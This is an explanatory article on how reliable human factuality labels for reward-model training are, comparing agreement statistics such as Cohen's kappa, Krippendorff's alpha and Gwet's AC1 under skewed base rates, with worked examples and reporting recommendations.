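# Agreement and reliability of human factuality labels used to train reward models

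## How a human factuality label becomes a reward

A factuality label is a recorded judgement that a claim, a sentence or a whole answer is true, false or not decidable. Developers of language models pay people, called annotators, to produce thousands of these labels. They use some to train reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and others to test automatic fact-checking software. In both uses, the developers treat the labels as the truth. They rarely have an answer key to check the labels against, so their main evidence that the labels are correct is how often two annotators, working separately, give the same one.

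A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls reward models proxy objectives because they stand in for what people want, which nobody can write down as a formula. Mathematics and programming tasks often don't need a reward model, because a program can check the final number or run the code. Checking whether a sentence about Chinese consumer law is true takes a person with a search engine, or a model trained to imitate that person. If an annotator marks false sentences as true, the reward model learns to score similar sentences highly, and training makes the language model produce more of them.

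### Three forms of factuality supervision

Annotators can label an answer piece by piece. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave workers a question, reference passages and a model's answer, and asked them to mark every stretch of text that contained an error. One category of error covered facts that were wrong or that the passages could not verify. They used the marks in that category to train a reward model that scores each sentence for factual errors alone. In their example, a sentence claiming that water takes longer to boil at high altitude gets −0.5 for factuality, and the next sentence, which says that water boils at a lower temperature there, gets +0.5. A single score for the whole answer would not distinguish between the two. They chose the sentence as the unit because of how well workers agreed. When two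 workers each labelled the same 300 examples, they seldom matched on exactly where an error began and ended, but they matched reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one.

A sentence can still hold several facts, so other projects split answers further into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators read the question and the full answer, inspected the evidence and marked claims as Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. A fixed rule then merged their marks into one gold label per claim, the final label that training or evaluation treats as correct. Under that rule, a Supported or Refuted mark backed by evidence overrode NotEnoughInfo. The rule settled 98% of the factuality labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest. Turning conflicting labels into one final label, or deciding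 to keep none, is called adjudication.

Verdicts on claims become a reward by counting. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses this formula for any answer in the required format:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{answer beats a reference answer})$$

Here T is the number of claims in the answer, F is the number that the checker marks as supported, and λ and μ are weights. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the last adds a fixed bonus if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model. For an answer with ten claims, nine of them supported, the first term is 9/11, or 0.82. If the checker wrongly rejects one of the nine, the term drops to 0.73. The checker at this stage is software, because no team of annotators could check claims fast enough for a training run. Human labels are the standard for testing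 it.

A reward can be poor even when the verdicts behind it are good. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares several recent factuality rewards and finds that they credit length, format or brevity rather than the factuality that benchmarks measure. Under one of them, FactGRPO, a true claim that does not address the prompt receives the same reward as one that does.

Annotators can also rate an answer as a whole rather than in parts. For *HelpSteer2*, an NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people score each answer from 0 to 4 on correctness and four other attributes, including helpfulness, then trained a reward model to predict all five scores. The final dataset holds 21,362 answers. Correctness and helpfulness ratings correlate at 0.943, which Wang and colleagues take to mean that factuality becomes the critical factor in helpfulness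 once nearly all answers are coherent. It could also mean that annotators who liked an answer scored it higher on both.

A whole-answer rating is also harder to apply consistently. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), a study of methods for auditing training data, includes two HelpSteer2 records in which users made very similar requests for literature on road-reporting systems for a student project. One answer listed citations that the auditors could not verify and received a helpfulness score of 4, the maximum. The other answer also lacked real sources but received a 1.

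The most common reward models learn from a choice between two answers, with no separate rating of truth. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. The published set has 40,476 comparisons. Training pushes the reward model to score the preferred answer above the other, but the preference does not record which sentence was false or whether falsehood was the reason for the choice. The project's guidelines also include a correctness rating, which combines truth with completeness. An answer in which every statement is true gets a 4 out of 5 if a little information is missing.

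In written justifications for their preferences, annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) seldom mentioned style (5.9%) or the sycophantic qualities that earlier research had found to influence such preferences (1.4%). People do not always know or report why they prefer something, so this is weak evidence that style had little effect.

### What the labels measure

A "factual" label can refer to correctness, which is whether a statement is true of the world, or to faithfulness, which is whether a given document supports the statement, true or not. In a standard example, a document accurately gives 1949 as the year George Orwell's novel *1984* was published, and a model relies on it to answer 1949 when asked when Orwell wrote the book. The answer is incorrect because Orwell wrote the novel in 1948. A strict annotator would also call it unfaithful, since publishing a book is different from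 writing it, while a lenient one would accept it as a paraphrase. The labels that Wu and colleagues collected are closer to faithfulness because they compare sentences with passages, while the HelpSteer ratings are meant to measure correctness.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent labelling gives the same labels, and validity is the degree to which the labels correctly measure what they are meant to measure. Suppose ten annotators, without looking it up, all mark as true the old claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. Their labels are perfectly reliable but all wrong. High agreement therefore does not rule out shared errors. If a claim has only one correct label, however, disagreement does show that there is an error, because at least one of the annotators who disagree must be wrong.

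The simplest measure of reliability is observed agreement, the share of items to which two or more annotators all give the same label. To validate the gold labels in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, two new annotators relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of factuality labels matched on 47 of them (94%). The new annotators worked from the passage used for each original judgement, so their agreement is evidence that people read a given passage the same way, but much weaker evidence that the original annotators had found the right passage.

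Chance-corrected agreement rescales observed agreement so that zero is the level expected if the annotators' labels were unrelated. The correction depends on the base rate, which is the share of items in a given class, here usually the share of claims that are false. When nearly all claims are true, two careless annotators who mark nearly everything "true" will agree nearly all the time.

### The Thinking-supervised Reward Model

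*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the Thinking-supervised Reward Model (TRM), a system from Tencent and the University of California, Davis, that treats correctness and faithfulness separately at every stage from annotation to reward. The researchers took 2,133 anonymised queries from Tencent's commercial search engine, with 8,648 answers and supporting documents, and used rules to split the answers into 93,322 sentences.

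Annotation ran in two stages. One annotator marked each sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the documents. A separate annotator then saw the query, the documents, the answer and the first annotator's label, and decided whether the sentence was correct. Ma and colleagues encouraged this second person to search the web and consult reference works and specialist databases, and asked for a short written reason that started from the question of faithfulness. Two yes-or-no labels give four combinations, and the appendix has an example of each:

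| Sentence in the answer | Faithful | Correct | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodka reaches at most 96% alcohol, in a Polish rectified spirit | Yes | Yes | The document gives the same figure and product |
| The E-Commerce Law makes a seller who fails to deliver pay three to ten times the price | Yes | No | The document makes this claim, but compensation follows the contract or the actual loss |
| 100 grams of ham sausage contains about 212 kcal | No | Yes | No direct source, but the answer is reasonable |
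| Drawing a cube teaches students to combine square and round forms | No | No | The document does not support it, and a cube does not teach this |

The consumer-law sentence shows why the second stage is needed, because a reward model that checked only for support in the documents would have rewarded it. Correctness labels can also involve a lot of judgement, as the last two rows show. The recorded reason for accepting 212 kcal is that ham sausage is fairly high in calories, which makes the number plausible but doesn't confirm it. Whether drawing cubes helps with round forms looks more like a question art teachers would disagree about than one a search can settle.

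Ma and colleagues then trained a language model to reproduce the annotators' faithfulness score, reason and correctness score, in that order, for every sentence. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward of c + 0.5f per sentence, where c is the correctness judgement and f is the faithfulness judgement. They added a bonus for catching an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one. Without these, the model's score on incorrect sentences fell during training, because most of the data made it more likely to answer "correct".

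Annotators marked 86.86% of the sentences correct. (Ma and colleagues once describe this as a share of answers, but their dataset table gives it as a share of sentences.) A model that called every sentence correct would therefore be right most of the time but detect no errors, so the main test uses the F1 score for detecting incorrect sentences. This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sentences that annotators labeled incorrect) and recall (the share of sentences labeled incorrect that the model flags). A conventional reward model trained on answer-level scores reached 0.256, one trained on sentence labels reached 0.319, and the best TRM variant reached 0.345.

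All three scores are low. In the test set, 12.14% of sentences are labeled "incorrect", so flagging every sentence would give an F1 of about 0.217. The answer-level model barely beats that, partly because it must give every sentence in an answer the same score. Separating faithfulness from correctness helped, but the best variant still missed most of the incorrect sentences. Its F1 scores on incorrect and correct sentences (0.345 and 0.924) imply a recall of about 30% and a precision of about 41% on the incorrect ones. Out of 9,254 test sentences, it found about 330 incorrect ones, missed about 790, and flagged about 470 that annotators had marked correct.

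Even so, the signal had some value in training. Ma and colleagues used it to train a second language model to answer questions, adding TRM's correctness score for each sentence to a preference score for the whole answer. On 94 difficult Tencent queries, the number of answers with no incorrect sentence rose from 48 to 59 with both scores, but only to 50 with TRM's score alone. On 100 queries from CRUD, a public Chinese dataset, it rose from 66 to 86 with both scores and to 84 with TRM's alone. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers. For the Tencent queries, the researchers gave it examples of wrong answers with the mistakes pointed out.

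The paper and its appendices give no figure for agreement between annotators. The procedure as described would not produce one, because one person judges faithfulness and another judges correctness, so a sentence marked "faithful" and "incorrect" is not a disagreement. The second annotator also sees the first one's label, so an error at the first stage can influence the second. The lack of an agreement figure makes the F1 scores harder to interpret, because a reward model that was right about every sentence would still lose points wherever the annotator was wrong. Without a second, independent set of labels, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between 0.345 and 1 is due to the model's errors and how much to the annotators'.

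After collecting that second set, Ma and colleagues, or anyone else who trains on human factuality labels, would have to make three decisions. The first is which agreement statistic to use, since it must remain informative when about seven in eight sentences are true. The second is how much agreement to require before using labels for training, which depends on how many wrong labels a given level of agreement allows. The third is how long a label stays valid, because two careful annotators can agree completely on a label that later becomes stale, meaning that it was right when they assigned it but is now wrong because the world changed.

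## Agreement statistics when most claims are true

Statisticians have proposed several ways to correct observed agreement for chance. These corrections give almost the same result when true and false claims are equally common. When nine claims in ten are true, a developer can correctly calculate an agreement of 0.44 or 0.88 from the same set of labels, depending on the correction.

### What each statistic means by chance

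With observed agreement written as $P_o$, most chance-corrected statistics have the form

$$\frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. The result is 1 if the annotators match on everything and negative if they match less often than chance predicts. The statistics differ in $P_e$, and each version of $P_e$ rests on a different idea of what careless labelling looks like.

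Take two annotators who label claims true or false. One calls a share $p_1$ of the claims true, the other a share $p_2$, and the average of the two is $p$. Cohen's kappa (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, uses

$$P_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

This is the agreement of two people who each keep their own rate of "true" labels but assign them without regard to the claims. Scott's pi (π), from 1955, gives both people the same rate:

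$$P_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The formulas for chance agreement in pi and kappa, which appear side by side in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, differ by $(p_1-p_2)^2/2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of claims each annotator calls true. The choice between them therefore matters only when one annotator is stricter than the other. For example, if two annotators both call 850 claims true and 50 false, and the strict one calls another 100 false while the lenient one calls them true, pi is 0.44 and kappa is 0.46. Kappa is slightly higher because the annotators apply different standards, which should not raise a measure of agreement. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this in *High agreement but low kappa* (1990) as one of two paradoxes. The other, that kappa can be low even when agreement is high, matters far more for factuality labels.

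Fleiss' kappa handles three or more annotators and, despite its name, extends Scott's pi. If a claim has $m$ labels, of which $n_k$ are of type $k$, the agreement on that claim is the share of matching pairs:

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

A claim with two "true" labels and one "false" scores 1/3, because one of its three pairs of labels matches. $P_o$ is the average of these scores over all claims, and $P_e$ is the sum of the squares of each label's share of the whole dataset. Every claim must have the same number of labels.

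Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement: $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short version for two annotators and two labels. In the notation used here it is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\,d}{n_T\, n_F}$$

where $d$ is the number of claims on which the annotators disagree, $n$ is the total number of labels (twice the number of claims), and $n_T$ and $n_F$ count the "true" and "false" labels. Chance here means drawing two labels from the pool of all labels without putting the first one back, which is where the $n-1$ comes from. Some algebra turns the formula into $\alpha = \pi + (1-\pi)/n$. As the dataset grows the second term vanishes, and alpha becomes Scott's pi.

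Krippendorff's alpha is not mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two annotators with no missing labels, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement statistics for language data, says it is. In an example from Krippendorff, two observers label ten items with 0 or 1. They match on six, and one observer uses the label 1 twice while the other uses it four times. Alpha is 0.095, kappa is 0.091 and pi is 0.048, but alpha is close to kappa only because the sample is small. With a hundred copies of the same ten pairs of labels, alpha drops to 0.048 while kappa stays at 0.091. A developer can ignore the difference between alpha and kappa if the annotators are about equally strict. Alpha or pi is the better choice if differences in strictness should lower the measured reliability.

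The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 for data in which one label dominates. With $K$ possible labels, and $p_k$ as the share of all labels that are of type $k$, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives its chance term as

$$P_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

which for two labels is $2p(1-p)$. Gwet's idea of carelessness is narrower than Cohen's. Annotators know the answer to most items and guess on the others, a guess is equally likely to land on any label, and a lopsided set of labels is a sign that guessing was rare. If 90% of labels are "true", the model implies that at least one annotator guessed on 36% of the claims ($4 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$). Half of those claims would match by luck, so $P_e$ is 0.18. Under Cohen's formula it would be 0.82. However skewed the labels are, Gwet's term can't rise above 0.5.

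### The same 90% agreement, twice

The table below applies these formulas to three sets of 1,000 claims. Half the labels are "true" in the balanced set, and 90% are "true" in the skewed set. In the last set, two annotators each label 90% of claims "true" without looking at them, and the table gives the expected counts.

| | Balanced | Skewed | Labels unrelated to the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "true" | 450 | 850 | 810 |
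| Both say "false" | 450 | 50 | 10 |
| Only the first says "false" | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Only the second says "false" | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Kappa, pi and alpha | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Agreement on "true" | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on "false" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

In the balanced set, every version of $P_e$ is 0.5, so kappa and AC1 are both (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. In the skewed set, Cohen's $P_e$ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which leaves only 0.18 between chance and perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement exceeds chance by 0.08, so kappa is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. Gwet's $P_e$ is 0.18, so AC1 is 0.72/0.82 = 0.88. Kappa is lower and AC1 is higher in the skewed set than in the balanced set, although the annotators disagree on 100 claims in both.

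The last two rows show class-specific agreement. For the label "false" it is

$$\frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

where $a$ is the number of claims that both annotators call false, and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that only one of them does. It answers a concrete question: if one annotator has marked a claim false, how likely is the other to have marked it false too? In the skewed set the answer is 50%. Observed agreement of 90% gives no hint of this, because the 850 easy matches on true claims swamp everything else.

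Class-specific agreement also has a chance level, equal to how common the label is. Annotators who labelled independently at these rates would match on 10% of their "false" labels and 90% of their "true" ones. Subtracting chance agreement from the skewed set's two figures and dividing by the maximum possible gain over chance gives (0.50 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.44 for "false" and (0.944 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.44 for "true". Both equal kappa, so its low value reflects how far the annotators' matches on either label exceed what their labelling rates alone would produce.

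### Is kappa too harsh, or AC1 too kind?

Critics of kappa think 0.44 is too low a score for the two annotators in the skewed column, who agree on nine claims in ten. Feinstein and Cicchetti's paradox is that this level of agreement can't produce a higher kappa when the labels are this uneven. The problem looks worse in extreme cases. If one annotator marks every claim true and the other marks any false, kappa is exactly 0, because observed agreement equals $P_e$. If both mark every claim true, kappa is undefined, because the formula gives 0 divided by 0.

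The critics' best argument is about skill. Imagine two annotators who each label 94.7% of true claims and 94.7% of false claims correctly, with independent errors. They match on 90% of claims in any dataset. Kappa nevertheless depends on which dataset they work on:

| Claims that are false | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "false" | "False" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 95% |
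| 10% | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 67% |
| 2% | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 27% |

The annotators are the same in every row, so a kappa of 0.24 does not show that they are incompetent. Kappa values are not comparable as measures of skill when they come from datasets with different base rates.

Researchers in several fields have accepted this argument. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, compared the two statistics on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients because of kappa's known problems. In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) applied AC1 to search engine evaluation, using two collections in which annotators had marked 73% and 85% of the documents as not relevant. They grouped the documents by meaning and measured how well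 language models matched the human labels in each cluster. In clusters where nearly all labels were the same, kappa fell towards zero but AC1 did not.

The case against AC1 is in the right-hand column of the first table, where two annotators who never look at the claims score 0.78. At the 86.86% share of correct sentences in the Tencent data, such annotators would match on 77% of sentences and score 0.70. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, attribute this to AC1's formula, which compares observed agreement with an expected rate of disagreement, whereas kappa uses an expected rate of agreement. With two labels, Gwet's $P_e$ is 1 minus Scott's, so AC1 subtracts less as the labels become more uneven. An AC1 of 0.78 therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a kappa of 0.78, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological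 studies* also warns against comparing them or applying kappa's verbal grades to AC1.

A milder version of the behaviour in the unrelated column is quite plausible in factuality work, even if Gwet's defenders can object that no real annotator labels claims without reading them. An annotator who is paid per item, finds most claims true and has no time to search will tend to mark claims true unless they look odd. Two such annotators agree on nearly all the true claims but flag different false ones.

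*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of this. Two researchers checked 100 language-model summaries of Reddit posts about harm from AI. For factuality, they judged whether the harm in the summary was present in the post, which makes this a faithfulness label in the sense used here. They agreed on 92 summaries, with a kappa of 0.292 and an AC1 of 0.910. Rowe and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the paradox and take the raw agreement and AC1 as evidence of strong reliability.

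Only one table of whole numbers fits all three of their figures. One researcher marked five summaries as unfaithful, the other marked seven, and they had two in common. Agreement on "unfaithful" was therefore 4/12, or 0.33. For a second question, whether the summary included the post's main harm, the same reasoning gives three and six negative marks, with one in common. Agreement on those negative marks was 0.22, even though AC1 was 0.923. This did little harm to the study, because the two researchers discussed their disagreements and settled on seven unfaithful summaries. If a project had trained a reward model on either researcher's labels alone, most of its examples of unfaithful summaries would have been ones the other researcher accepted.

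Automated judges can produce the same pattern. In *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), three language models judged whether another model had failed an adversarial test, and each judge answered "fail" 90% to 97% of the time. One pair of judges agreed on 87% of responses but had a kappa of −0.05. One of them passed 3% of responses, the other passed 10%, and they disagreed on 13%, so they passed none of the same responses. Khandelwal calls the high figures "mostly base-rate agreement" and reports how often the judges disagreed in each category of task.

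AC1's dependence on the base rate also complicates comparisons between parts of a dataset. In one of their tests for a biased judge, Mohtadi and Demartini look for queries on which AC1 is above 0.8 in one cluster and below 0.2 in another. Labels unrelated to the documents would score 0 in a cluster with an even split and about 0.90 in a cluster where 95% of labels are the same, so a judge that was equally useless in both clusters could meet the test.

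The two sides mostly answer different questions. In the skill table, kappa falls as false claims become rarer, even though the annotators are just as skilled, but the last column shows that their "false" labels also become less reliable. When 2% of claims are false, 73% of these careful annotators' "false" labels are mistakes, because a small error rate on the many true claims produces more wrong labels than there are false claims to find. Kappa and the agreement on "false" fall as those labels get worse, while AC1 rises. A factuality reward depends on the "false" labels, because a reward model that has learned only to approve will not discourage false statements. Kappa's low values are therefore informative for this purpose, and AC1 is close to useless without the counts behind it.

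The practical solution is to publish the four counts, from which readers can calculate the other agreement statistics, and to report kappa or alpha together with the agreement on "false". To avoid misleading readers, a developer who also wants to report AC1 can include the value that unrelated labels at the same rates would get, for example "0.88, against 0.78 for annotators who ignore the claims".

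### Why preference labels mostly escape the problem

In a preference comparison, the labels are "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better". The order of the answers is arbitrary, and if the developer shuffles it, each label makes up about half the total, however much the answers differ in quality. $P_e$ is then 0.5 under Cohen's, Scott's and Gwet's formulas, and all three statistics reduce to $2P_o - 1$. Annotators who agree on 80% of comparisons have a kappa and an AC1 of 0.60, and neither statistic adds information beyond the 80% agreement rate.

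A moderate bias towards the first answer barely raises $P_e$, which reaches only 0.52 if both annotators choose that answer 60% of the time. Skew returns if the order carries information, for instance if the stronger model's answer always comes first. A "no preference" option can also bring it back, because that label stays the same when the answers swap places. So can ratings of how much better an answer is, if annotators rarely use the ends of the scale.

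Shuffling the order of the answers balances the labels but doesn't make factual errors more common. Suppose that in one comparison out of ten, only one answer contains a false statement. Annotators could choose at random in those comparisons, agree on 94.4% of the others, and still show 90% agreement overall. To detect this, the developer has to calculate agreement separately for the comparisons where only one answer contains a false statement, which requires a factuality label for each answer.

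### Ratings, missing labels and marked passages

Ratings on a scale need a statistic that counts a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 4. Weighted kappa does this for two annotators:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the first annotator rates $i$ and the second rates $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance given how often each annotator uses each rating, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. Linear weights use the distance between the ratings, $|i-j|$, and quadratic weights use its square. Wang and colleagues used a weighted kappa for HelpSteer2, which has a 0-to-4 scale. On that scale, quadratic weights penalize a four-point gap 16 times as heavily as a one-point gap. If every mismatch has the same penalty, the formula gives ordinary kappa.

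Alpha can use penalties in the same way with any number of annotators. Its ordinal version measures the distance between two ratings by how many of the dataset's ratings lie between them, so a step across a crowded part of the scale counts for more. For one small dataset with five values, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 if every mismatch counts fully, 0.815 with ordinal distances and 0.849 if the values are treated as numbers with equal steps. Readers therefore need to know which distance a paper used when it reports alpha for a rating scale.

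Skew affects agreement statistics for ratings just as it does for true-or-false labels. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) asked two tax-law experts to rate, on scales from 1 to 5, material that a language model had extracted from Italian court judgments. When the experts rated the form of 28 summaries, they gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Weighted kappa was nevertheless −0.11, while AC2, the weighted version of AC1, was 0.98. Piccioli and colleagues prefer AC2 and describe kappa as unstable when nearly every rating is the same.

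The experts' average ratings (4.86 and 4.93) show that both gave a 5 to 22 summaries, one gave a 4 to four of the others, and the second gave a 4 to the remaining two. The experts agree that the summaries are well written, and −0.11 expresses that agreement poorly. However, they didn't agree on any summary that was worse than the rest, and training a reward model requires knowing which summaries are worse.

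Missing labels are normal in large projects, where three people may label one answer and five another. Krippendorff's alpha allows the number of labels to vary between items, which Fleiss' kappa does not. Alpha compares every ordered pair of labels within an item and divides each pair's weight by one less than the item's number of labels. An item with five labels forms 20 ordered pairs, each with a weight of 1/4, so it counts as five labels. Alpha excludes items with a single label. In Krippendorff's example, four observers label 12 items, with seven labels missing. One of the remaining 41 labels is the only one on its item, so alpha uses the other 40.

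Ignoring missing labels works well if the gaps are accidental. If annotators skip the claims they find hard, the remaining labels will make them look more reliable than they are. Treating "not decidable" as a missing label can have the same effect. Suppose two annotators both call 800 claims true, 50 false and 20 not decidable. They split between true and false on another 30. On the last 100, one says "not decidable" while the other says "true" (60 claims) or "false" (40 claims). With three labels, observed agreement is 87% and alpha is 0.53. If the developer treats "not decidable" as missing, agreement rises to 97% and alpha to 0.75, but only because the 100 claims on which the annotators disagreed about decidability have been dropped.

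When annotators mark passages in a text, there is no fixed list of items, so kappa can't be computed because it needs a count of the items that both left unmarked. James recommends treating one annotator's passages as the answer key and computing the F1 score of the other's. Either annotator can serve as the key, because swapping the roles exchanges precision and recall and leaves F1 unchanged. Piccioli and colleagues' experts also listed the legal issues in 20 judgments. One found 47 issues and the other found 37, all of which were on the first expert's list. Precision is 100% with the first expert's list as the key and 79% with the second's, and F1 is 88% either way.

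This F1 score is the same as class-specific agreement, which is twice the number of shared marks divided by the total number of marks. The F1 of 0.345 that Ma and colleagues' reward model reached on incorrect sentences can therefore be compared with the agreement between two annotators on the label "incorrect". If Ma and colleagues had a second set of labels that matched the first with an F1 of 0.4, their model would be nearly as good as a second annotator, but it would be much worse than one if the labels matched at 0.9.

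Measuring agreement on marked passages requires a rule for when two marks match. Suppose one annotator marks "born in 1948 in Leeds" and another marks only "1948". Exact matching gives an F1 of 0. Counting words gives 0.33, which is twice the one shared word divided by the six words in the two marks. Counting sentences gives 1, because both marks are in the same sentence. The sentence-level figure suits a reward model that scores sentences, and the word-level figure suits one that scores individual words. James also lists a statistic called gamma (γ), which aligns the annotators' passages, penalises differences in position and label, and corrects for chance, but requires heavy computation.

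### How precise is an agreement figure?

Researchers often measure agreement on a small sample and report a single number. James cites a review by Klie and colleagues of 591 language datasets, and notes that many papers give kappa-type statistics without accounting for sample size or class imbalance. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* reports 47 matches among 50 relabelled claims. Even if the claims are independent, the true agreement rate could be between about 84% and 98%.

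Claims from the same answer are seldom independent, because they share a topic and sources, and an annotator who misreads a source gets several of them wrong together. The Tencent answers average 10.8 sentences. If annotator agreement on one sentence has a correlation of just 0.1 with agreement on another from the same answer, the sentences in a sample of these answers carry about half as much information as the same number of unrelated sentences.

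The bootstrap deals with this if it resamples whole answers. The analyst randomly draws as many answers as the original sample contains, with replacement, keeping each answer's claims and labels together. The analyst then recalculates the statistic, repeats both steps several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Piccioli and colleagues did this 10,000 times with court judgments as the unit. Their F1 for legal issues was 88%, with an interval from 79% to 98%. Standard formulas are riskier, at least for Fleiss' kappa. Gwet shows in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the variance formula in wide use, including in the SPSS statistics package, is not valid for confidence intervals.

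Intervals for the rare label are usually much wider than intervals for overall agreement. In a bootstrap of Rowe and colleagues' 100 summaries, about 13% of the resamples would contain neither of the two summaries that both researchers marked as unfaithful, so the 95% interval for agreement on "unfaithful" starts at zero. A developer can narrow the interval by adding claims that are likely to be false to the reliability sample, but must then weight the results back to the original mix, because kappa and the agreement on "false" both change with the base rate. A bootstrap over answers also doesn't measure how much the results would change with a different group of annotators, and no interval can measure this from only two annotators.

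The table below matches common label designs to the statistics worth reporting. Each statistic needs an interval from a bootstrap over whole answers.

| Label design | Statistics to report | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| True or false, two annotators | The four counts, observed agreement, kappa or alpha, agreement on "false" | High observed agreement that comes only from true claims |
| True or false, three or more annotators per claim | Fleiss' kappa or alpha, agreement on "false" over all pairs of annotators | One unusually strict or lenient annotator disappearing into the average |
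| True, false or not decidable | Alpha with three labels, agreement on each label | Treating "not decidable" as missing |
| Different numbers of labels per claim | Alpha, number of claims with only one label | Annotators skipping the hard claims |
| Ratings on a scale | Weighted kappa (two annotators) or ordinal alpha, the spread of ratings, agreement on low ratings | Nearly all ratings at the top of the scale |
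| Preference between two answers in random order | Observed agreement, also for the pairs that differ in factual accuracy | Agreement on style concealing disagreement on facts |
| Marked passages | F1 between annotators, by exact passage and by sentence | A matching rule that doesn't fit what the reward model scores |

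## What an agreement threshold says about label error

Many projects accept human labels once kappa or alpha passes a fixed value, usually 0.60, 0.667 or 0.80. None of these values is based on a sound calculation of how many labels would be wrong. That number can be calculated under simple assumptions, and it depends heavily on what share of the claims are false.

### Where the cut-offs come from

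The best-known scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks so that they could use consistent wording in a worked example. In that example, two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists agreed on fewer than half of the patients in each city (64 of 149 in Winnipeg and 33 of 69 in New Orleans), which gives kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair" on this scale.

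*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.80 rule to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of material such as newspaper articles. Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be statistically insignificant when the coding had a reliability below 0.80. In the 1990s, language researchers turned this into a general test of data quality and treated values from 0.667 to 0.80 as enough for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff had suggested the lower limit with many reservations, and he later considered even 0.80 a low standard. His reason for choosing 0.80 doesn't carry over to reward models, because training a model on labels is different from correlating two variables.

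In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) judge reliability by whether the remaining unreliability is tolerable for the analysis that follows. They let the researcher choose the minimum acceptable alpha, then estimate the risk that the true alpha is below it. In their example, five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles, with an alpha of 0.76. Using a bootstrap, they estimated a risk of about 1% that the true alpha was below 0.70 and 95% that it was below 0.80.

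In *Interrater reliability*, McHugh (2012) thought the Landis and Koch scale, which the article credits to Cohen, was too generous for health care, and called any kappa below 0.60 inadequate. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* used both scales to grade agreement on readings of blood-flow traces. It lists McHugh's stricter categories, in which 0.60 to 0.79 is "moderate" agreement and "strong" agreement starts at 0.80.

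McHugh's justification for the limit miscalculates the number of errors. McHugh treats 80% agreement as proof that 20% of the data are erroneous. But when two annotators disagree about whether a claim is true, one of them is right, so 20% disagreement accounts for an average error rate of 10% per annotator. Errors that both annotators make on the same claim add to that rate but don't appear as disagreement. McHugh also suggests squaring kappa to estimate the accuracy of the data. By that rule, a kappa of 0.60 would mean 36% accuracy, which is lower than the 50% expected from tossing a coin on true-or-false claims.

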